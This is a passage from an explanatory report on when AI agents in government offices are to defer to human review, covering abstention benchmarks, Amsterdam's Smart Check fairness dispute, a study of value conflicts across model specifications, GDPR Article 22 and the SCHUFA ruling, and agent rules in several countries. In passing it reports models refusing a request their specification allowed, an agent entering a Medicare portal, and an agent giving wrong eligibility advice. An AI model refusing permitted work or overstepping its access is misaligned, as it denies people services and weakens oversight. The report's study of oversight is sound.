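The argument's first step assumes that a new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This fails for a case from a new source, which may well come last. Even when the source stays the same, the 90% is an average over all cases. If 95% of an office's claims are ordinary and the correct option survives in 93% of them, the office meets its target even if the correct option survives in only 40% of the unusual claims. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many robots request help at the same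 time.

### Whether language models know when to ask

A language model's ability to solve a problem poorly predicts whether it will notice missing information. In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Kim and Wang removed one necessary fact from logic, planning and maths problems and had models choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on the maths but chose the right question 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. Many models failed to identify the missing fact even in problems they could solve when complete.

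Training models to reason at length may have made this worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions that had no known answer, lacked information or rested on a false premise. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to decline to answer by 24% on average.

Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, mostly with written questions rather than tasks with tools. The 2026 tests described in the section on coding agents are closer to an agent's work. In those tests, the newest models held back reliably only when their tools showed a warning sign, so an operator has to make sure that signs of an unfamiliar situation reach the agent.

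### Novelty in a public office

A new law is the hardest kind of novelty for software to detect, because the claims look the same as before and only the correct answers have changed. Distance, disagreement and confidence can all miss it. The people who follow legislation have to tell the agent's operator which decisions a change affects, and a person should approve those decisions until the office has evidence that the agent gets them right. That evidence takes time to collect. If staff check 300 decisions under the new law and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In the first section's payment example, review stopped being worthwhile once the error rate fell to about 0.67%. Showing with the same confidence that the agent's error rate is below that level would take about 450 decisions without an error.

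A disaster is more like the San Francisco power cut. After a flood, thousands of people may apply for help from temporary addresses and without documents, so nearly every claim would trigger a review for missing evidence. Some of the staff may have lost their homes too. Reviewing each claim separately would create a queue like the one above, and a family without money can't wait for it to clear. A senior official could decide once that people from the flooded districts don't need proof of address for 30 days, and the agent could apply that decision to everyone it covers. The office should also watch for a sudden rise in requests for review, as Waymo now does, since that may be the first sign that something has happened.

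Unusual households usually turn up one at a time, when staff are free to look at them. A distance measure can flag many of them, but it flags the same people repeatedly. A grandmother raising a toddler will still be statistically rare at her next renewal, and if the agent sends her claim to a person every time, she'll wait longer than other claimants for money she is equally entitled to. The office can avoid some of these delays by recording how the caseworker resolved her case and letting the agent rely on that decision until her circumstances or the rules change.

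## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and conflicting public values

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began developing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Any rule that selects applications for extra checks burdens the people who submitted them. The city tried to spread the burden of wrongful investigations fairly, but different definitions of fairness required different models. The city dropped Smart Check after a pilot in 2023.

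Smart Check ranked applications by a risk score, and staff did everything that followed, so it was not an AI agent. But an agent that selected claims for checks would raise the same value conflict, and it might act on its selection before anyone noticed.

### How Smart Check selected applications

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Applicants under investigation may wait longer for their money. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases. It projected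 savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

The model calculated its score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Each of them could correct a mistake about one applicant, but none could see whether the model flagged one group more than another.

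The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to wrongly flag that group more often too. The past cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four ways to measure whether the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally. Privacy law barred the city from releasing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind.

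| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

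Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because flags on them were more often mistaken.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that wrongful investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

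Even a model that met this standard would have left a gap between the two groups. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, which leaves 53% and 40% that were in order. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The 47% and 60% are uncertain because they depend on investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

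### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply. In group A, 50 applications contain a serious error, and in group B, 20 do. A model finds 80% of the errors in each group, which is 40 in A and 16 in B. It also wrongly flags 10 people in group A. How many people it may wrongly flag in group B depends on which measure has to match:

| | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged | False positive share | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
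|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, to match share flagged | 34 | 50% | 34% | 42.5% | 68% |
| Group B, to match false positive share | 10 | 26% | 10% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Group B, to match false positive rate | 16 | 32% | 16% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, to match false discovery rate | 4 | 20% | 4% | 5% | 20% |

Each version matches group A on one measure and differs on the other three. The reason is that the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applications with a real error. If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and t the share of errors the model finds, then

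false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + tb)

If f and t are the same in both groups, a larger share of flags must be wrong in the group with the lower b, because it has more correct applications to flag by mistake and fewer errors to find. The designers could match both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate across groups only by letting t differ. With a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the model would have to miss 40 of group A's 50 errors to give group A the same 50% false discovery rate as group B.

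A model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. A perfect model would score zero on all three measures of error in both groups. But it would still flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which a city committed to equal flagging would consider unfair.

Better data could therefore have reduced the conflict, but it could not have settled which measure Amsterdam should use. To choose one, the city had to answer a political question: whether it owed equal treatment to groups as a whole, to people who had done nothing wrong, or to people under suspicion. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said such matters were "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Yet the council had no vote on the measure. Its members learned of the project in March 2023,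 the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

### The correction and the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

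To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applications that were in order. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. So did the gap between other applicants and full-time parents, whose results the team had never checked.

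In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications with a real problem. Lighthouse suspects the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, because problems were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

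The city's account is more favourable. Its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version is more credible on performance because it rests on published counts, and the city's page gives none. But the city's view of the bias analysis is reasonable. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 100 people from a group with equal numbers of men and women. A 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The city would need nearly 400 wrongful flags before a gap of that size was clearly more than chance, and in a live pilot each one could mean an investigation of someone who had done nothing wrong.

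Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because he couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

The value conflict remained after the city stopped the model and returned to caseworkers, whose mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

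### The Participation Council's objections

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate because, by its count, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

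The developers removed age and some other variables and took more care with personal data, but they continued the project. The city was asking how to divide wrongful investigations fairly, while the council was asking whether finding a small number of fraudulent claims justified scoring everyone who applied. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, missed this difference when he said there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to approve. The four fairness measures don't address the council's question, because a model can meet any of them and still examine the data of thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

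Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, shared the council's doubts. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such an algorithm could have used similar data to serve a different public aim.

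### How an agent could notice a value conflict

The simplest method is to work out the answer under each aim separately and compare the results. The housing agent in the first section, which has one free flat, could rank the families once by waiting time and once by need. If the same family came first both times, the aims wouldn't conflict in that case and the agent could go ahead. If different families came first and the council hadn't said which aim takes priority, the agent would stop and show an official both rankings. This method takes little effort and is easy to audit, but it covers only aims that someone has written down.

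An agent could examine each of 1,600 applications perfectly and still miss the conflict in Amsterdam, because a single file contains a score and a cut-off but nothing to show that the model wrongly flags one group more than another. The office has to compare results across groups at regular intervals, which requires data on nationality, gender and parenthood, some of which the designers had deliberately kept out of the model. It can store that data separately, so that auditors can use it and the agent can't.

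Disagreement among several AI models could serve as a trigger for human oversight when values conflict in ways that nobody has listed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied such disagreement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had language models write requests in which satisfying one value meant giving up some of the other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

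They gave more than 300,000 such scenarios to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 would give about 1.8, while scores of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 would give about 0.5. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models differed substantially.

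The researchers then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. The figures below count unclear verdicts as failures.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

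The increase in the first column is partly automatic, because more varied answers are more likely to include one that breaks a rule. The second column is more informative, because if five models try different approaches and all fail, the rules themselves may conflict. Zhang and colleagues found cases where the rules seemed to conflict, such as requests for risky information that might serve legitimate research. Models had to either break a safety rule by answering or break the instruction to assume good intentions by refusing.

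### Disagreement as a trigger

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although their specification required them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Many people would agree with the refusal, so breaching the specification isn't necessarily wrong. But a trigger based on disagreement between models would have missed the conflict between accuracy and openness to all views, because the models all responded the same way.

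Such misses could outnumber the catches. When the researchers sorted scenarios by how much the five models disagreed, all five failed in 0.7% of the low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% of the high-disagreement ones. If these rates held in a benefits office where 500 of 10,000 cases produced high disagreement, the trigger would catch about 49 cases in which every model broke the rules and miss about 67, because low-disagreement cases would be far more common.

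Models with similar training can share a mistake, as with the outdated eligibility rules in the previous section. Using models from several developers helps because their priorities differ. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to put efficiency first. All twelve models are now out of date, so these leanings may have changed. Models from one developer could still agree on a case because they share the same leanings, and an office could mistake that agreement for evidence that the case is easy.

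Models can also disagree over things that don't matter to the decision. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some added safety advice and others didn't, so the case counted as high disagreement even though the judges found every answer compliant. An office can avoid many of these false alarms by comparing only what the models would do. If all the models would pay a claim but draft different letters, the agent can proceed.

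Even with that change, disagreement doesn't show why the models differ, since one may have misread a date. The AI judges agreed with each other in only about 67% to 77% of cases, depending on the pair, so another model can't reliably tell a real conflict from a mistake. The trigger helps find cases a person should look at, and repeated disagreement over the same type of case may mean that the office's rules are unclear. Agreement between models shouldn't be a reason to skip a review that another trigger requires.

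### Who should rank the values

When an agent stops because of a value conflict, someone has to decide which aim comes first. An official could decide each case, or an elected or otherwise accountable body could set one order of priority for all cases.

The best reason to leave the decision to an official is that nobody can foresee every case. Suppose the council has ruled that urgent need comes before waiting time, but the family in greater need could move into another suitable flat next week, while the other family would have to wait another year. An official who knows this can give today's flat to the second family and house both within days, whereas an agent that applied the ranking strictly would give it to the first and leave the second waiting. Rules that avoid such results are hard to write. Even OpenAI's specification, a detailed document by specialists, contained contradictory instructions.

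The best reason for a fixed ranking is that the public can see it, argue about it and vote out the people who chose it. When officials decide case by case, a pattern can emerge that nobody chose. Amsterdam's caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city measured this only because it was building a model to replace them. A fixed ranking also keeps an applicant's result from depending on which official opens the file. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025), a research brief on Amsterdam, describes public participation as a way to deliberate on values and trade-offs. That is easier when there is one general rule to discuss than when the choices are scattered over thousands of files.

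Some value conflicts can't be settled case by case. An official reviewing one application can't equalise false positives between groups, so a body responsible for the whole system has to choose the fairness measure. The housing conflict arises in individual cases, but the council can still set the usual order of priority and let officials depart from it if they give written reasons. If officials keep departing from it for the same reason, the council should reconsider the rule.

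Politicians may prefer to leave the ranking of aims vague, because any clear ranking would disappoint someone. The agent should then keep sending these cases to officials and record which aims conflicted. If the agent chose between the aims itself, the housing policy would depend on which company's model the council had bought.

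## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions with legal effect

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. In Amsterdam, employees handled every application that Smart Check flagged, so the city could argue that people made the decisions. In December 2023, a month after the city stopped its pilot, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about credit scores that a step before the final decision can count as a decision the law restricts. The ruling matters for AI agents because someone else gives final approval to much of the work they do.

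### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect because it settles what the state owes the claimant. Refusing a loan may leave the applicant's rights unchanged, since banks rarely have a duty to lend, but the GDPR's explanatory notes list the automatic refusal of online credit among the decisions covered.

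Article 22 is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the CJEU treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An office therefore can't automate refusals and step in only when someone complains.

An organisation may still automate the decision under three exceptions, which apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and consent means little when claimants could lose their income by refusing, so the office will usually need a law that authorises the automation. German social law, for example, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if nothing about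 the case requires an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would not pick up, which comes close to making novelty a legal trigger for oversight.

Even when an exception allows an automated decision, people can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 explicitly grants these rights for decisions based on contracts or consent, and the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee them too. A decision based on sensitive data, such as health records, also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a disability benefit is harder to automate than one that depends only on income.

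A person must take part before the decision takes effect unless an exception applies. If one does, the system may decide alone, and a person steps in afterwards if the claimant asks.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes how Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out, even if Uber later restored the account. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the process. Uber has appealed. According to Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*,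 the company calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

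OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred a question to the CJEU as case C-634/21. It wanted to know whether producing a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The CJEU went through the three conditions:

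1. **A decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its explanatory notes say that a decision may include a "measure". The court considered this broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. **Solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and the question itself described the score as automated.
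3. **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would have no duty under the GDPR to explain the logic of its score, because it would not have made an automated decision. The lender might have that duty but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant could get an explanation from neither, and companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

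Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful in these circumstances unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

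Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. If banks had treated it as one factor among many, the same score might have fallen outside Article 22. A developer therefore can't tell from the software alone whether its output counts as a decision. The answer can also change, for example if officials check an agent's recommendations carefully in its first month but accept nearly all of them a year later.

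### When an official signs what an agent has prepared

Suppose an agent prepares a claim for housing benefit. The claimant earns €1,200 a month, and the income limit is €1,500. Her bank statement also shows a €900 deposit, a loan from her sister that should not count as income. The agent counts it, calculates a total of €2,100 and recommends refusal. The official sees the total and the limit, which together justify refusal, and signs.

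The official issued the refusal, but the agent's classification of the deposit determined it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, that classification could itself be a decision, because it evaluates the claimant's finances, involves no person and, if officials almost always sign, leads almost automatically to refusal. The official's signature might then not take the classification outside Article 22, just as the banks' final decisions did not take SCHUFA's scoring outside it.

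The analogy is imperfect because the CJEU was concerned about a gap between two organisations, whereas here one office runs the agent and signs the refusal, so the claimant knows whom to ask for an explanation. A court might treat the refusal as the only decision and examine whether the official took any real part in it. For this claimant the result would probably be the same, since the official never saw the deposit. The distinction would matter more if the office bought its assessments from a company that kept its method secret.

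An office can measure how strongly its officials rely on the agent. If they confirm 98% of the refusals it recommends, they may be signing without reading, or most of these claims may plainly fail. The office could give officials 200 of these claims, chosen at random, with the original documents but without the agent's summary or recommendation. If they refuse 196, or 98%, the agent hardly changes the result. If they refuse only 150, or 75%, the recommendation seems to determine about 23 claims in every 100. An office that did well on this test could still fall under Article 22, because the CJEU found it enough that low scores almost always led to refusals.

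### What makes human involvement meaningful

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and regulators take the same view. If "solely" in Article 22 were read literally, an organisation could escape the article by having someone click a button. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has also advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation and take other factors into account.

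In the housing example, the official needs the power to grant the claim despite the recommendation. She must know that a loan isn't income, and she needs to see the bank statement and have enough time to read it. Even then she may miss the error, but how well she reviews the claim is a separate question from whether her involvement counts under the law.

These standards describe the reviewer more than the point at which she enters the process. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify systems by what a person's input can change. They model the system as a program that can pause and put a question to a person. The question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three arrangements, shown here for the housing claim:

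| Arrangement | Real questions | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Lets the refusal go out or blocks it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Receives the evidence and chooses between granting and refusing |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Tells the agent how to treat the deposit, then answers later questions |

An approval gate that offers only "approve" or "block" is trivial monitoring by this definition. The name understates its value, because blocking a wrongful refusal can keep a family housed while someone reviews the file, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a system can be a crucial safety role. But an official who can only block the refusal can't correct the classification behind it. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because people can find problems before the final output. However, after many exchanges between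 an official and an agent, it becomes harder to establish who was responsible for a mistake.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also resisted this change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to drop it.

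A second compromise text followed in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that text, confirms that it kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The text did clarify that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception even though it employs loan officers, but the change would not help a benefits office, which has no contract with its claimants.

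The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the existing Article 22 remains law.

### The UK's "significant decision"

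The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a "significant decision" is one with a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, which writes the regulators' standard into the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, and this could clarify or weaken the rule.

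The trigger is almost the same as in the EU, but the consequence is different. The Act generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the framework more permissive because companies can now rely on their legitimate interests, but adds that this doesn't mean Uber's process would have been lawful in the UK.

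The rules remain stricter for sensitive data. A UK office that has a legal basis for processing claimants' income data could let an agent refuse a claim on income alone and offer human review afterwards. If the decision relied even partly on medical evidence, the agent could decide without a human only with the claimant's explicit consent or under narrow conditions that include a substantial public interest.

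### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The label can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, so unlike Article 22, it isn't limited to solely automated decisions.

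The "principal basis" test resembles the CJEU's finding that lenders drew strongly on the score, and it raises the same problem of proof. If the housing agent worked for a federal agency, its recommendation would probably be high-impact even if the official were attentive. However, the memorandum would not cover many American benefits offices, because states run programmes such as food assistance.

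Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. These rules don't require a person to approve each decision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations.

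The deadline for applying these practices passed in April 2026. M-25-21 is an instruction within the executive branch, and a president can replace it without Congress. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was about a year old.

### Oversight by design under the EU's AI Act

Whether Article 14 of the AI Act applies depends on the system's purpose. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under a separate article, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

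Article 14 requires approval before action only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A benefits agent must be designed so that people can intervene, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to intervene in a particular claim.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's institutions agreed a new timetable in May 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and adopted it in June. The duties will apply to high-risk uses such as benefits and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a claimant whom an agent wrongly refuses has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

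| Rule | Who has to comply | What triggers it | When a person acts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people using personal data | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| UK 2025 Act | Organisations under UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards, on request | In force |
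| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | AI output as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect | During use as appropriate, with review or appeal afterwards | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | A listed use | While the system is in use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

In the EU and the UK, the restriction on automated decisions doesn't apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. This gives organisations a reason to add a person at low cost and call the involvement meaningful. M-25-21 and the AI Act remove much of that incentive because they apply whether or not a person signs off on the decision.

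The EU's Platform Work Directive also has a wider trigger than Article 22's "solely". It provides for human review of decisions that automated systems have "taken or supported", according to *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026). It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. For drivers like Uber's, that requirement is fixed, whereas Article 22 leaves room to argue about how much an employee contributed to the decision. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

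### Legal effect as a trigger

A trigger based on legal effect doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If the law reserves refusals for a person, an agent that is 99.9% sure a claim fails must still stop. The office can list the relevant acts in advance, such as refusing, reducing, stopping or reclaiming a benefit, and have the case system block the commands that record them. This list would catch the wrongly stopped benefit that all four triggers in the Medicare comparison missed. The list is also more direct than Canada's method, which starts from a similar definition of a decision but uses a score to decide whether a person must make it.

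The trigger can cause many false alarms because favourable decisions have legal effects too. If an office grants 8,000 of 10,000 claims in full and staff review all 10,000, most reviews will be of decisions that few claimants would contest. Legislation could allow automatic grants but require a person to decide refusals. Some mistaken grants would get through, though, and a claimant who has spent the money may have to repay it.

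An agent can harm someone without making a formal decision. Suppose an agent answering enquiries tells a caller, wrongly, that she earns too much for a benefit, and she never applies. The office has issued no refusal for her to appeal. A lawyer might argue that the advice affected her as significantly as a decision would, but she would first have to learn that it was wrong. The agent that entered the Medicare portal made no decision about any individual either. Article 22 also wouldn't cover a company whose licence an agent revoked, because the GDPR protects people and not companies, although M-25-21 includes effects on organisations.

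It can also be hard to say which of an agent's steps is the decision. An agent may take 40 steps on a claim, many of which influence the result a little. If every one of those steps counted, the official would have to redo the work, but if only the last one counted, she would sign the refusal without seeing the deposit.

To find which of the agent's judgments matter to the legal act, software can recalculate the claim with each one reversed in turn and show the official those that would change the outcome. She would see the judgment about whether the €900 was a loan, because treating it as one would turn the refusal into a grant, but not a judgment about the spelling of the claimant's street, which wouldn't affect the outcome. The method would miss two judgments that change the outcome only when both are reversed, unless the software also tests pairs. It also can't test evidence that the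 agent never collected, so the official needs a list of the documents the agent requested and those it set aside.

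## Rules written for AI agents in Singapore, Australia and the UAE

The laws in the previous section apply to automated decisions in general, but in 2026 three governments published guidance or plans specifically for AI agents. Singapore advises organisations to require human approval for certain kinds of action and gives examples. Australia requires human oversight of its agencies' agents but lets each agency choose between approving actions and monitoring them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its federal services to agents by 2028. It appears to have published no thresholds, although a minister has said that agents may not make decisions affecting someone's livelihood.

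### Singapore's four kinds of checkpoint

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's telecoms and media sectors, first published its framework for agents in January 2026. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), updated on 5 June, is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, in business or government. IMDA advises these organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, and suggests four kinds:

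| Kind of checkpoint | IMDA's examples |
|---|---|
| High-stakes actions and decisions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, actions that may create liability |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments |
| Outlier or atypical behaviour | Using a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
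| User-defined limits | Purchases above an amount the user has set |

The examples of irreversible actions are easy to write into software, but they also cover many harmless actions. Suppose an agent in a benefits office sends 400 letters and makes 100 payments a day. If each approval takes three minutes, approving everything would take 25 staff hours a day, which is full-time work for more than three people. Most of the letters might be appointment reminders. IMDA would leave the office to decide which letters matter.

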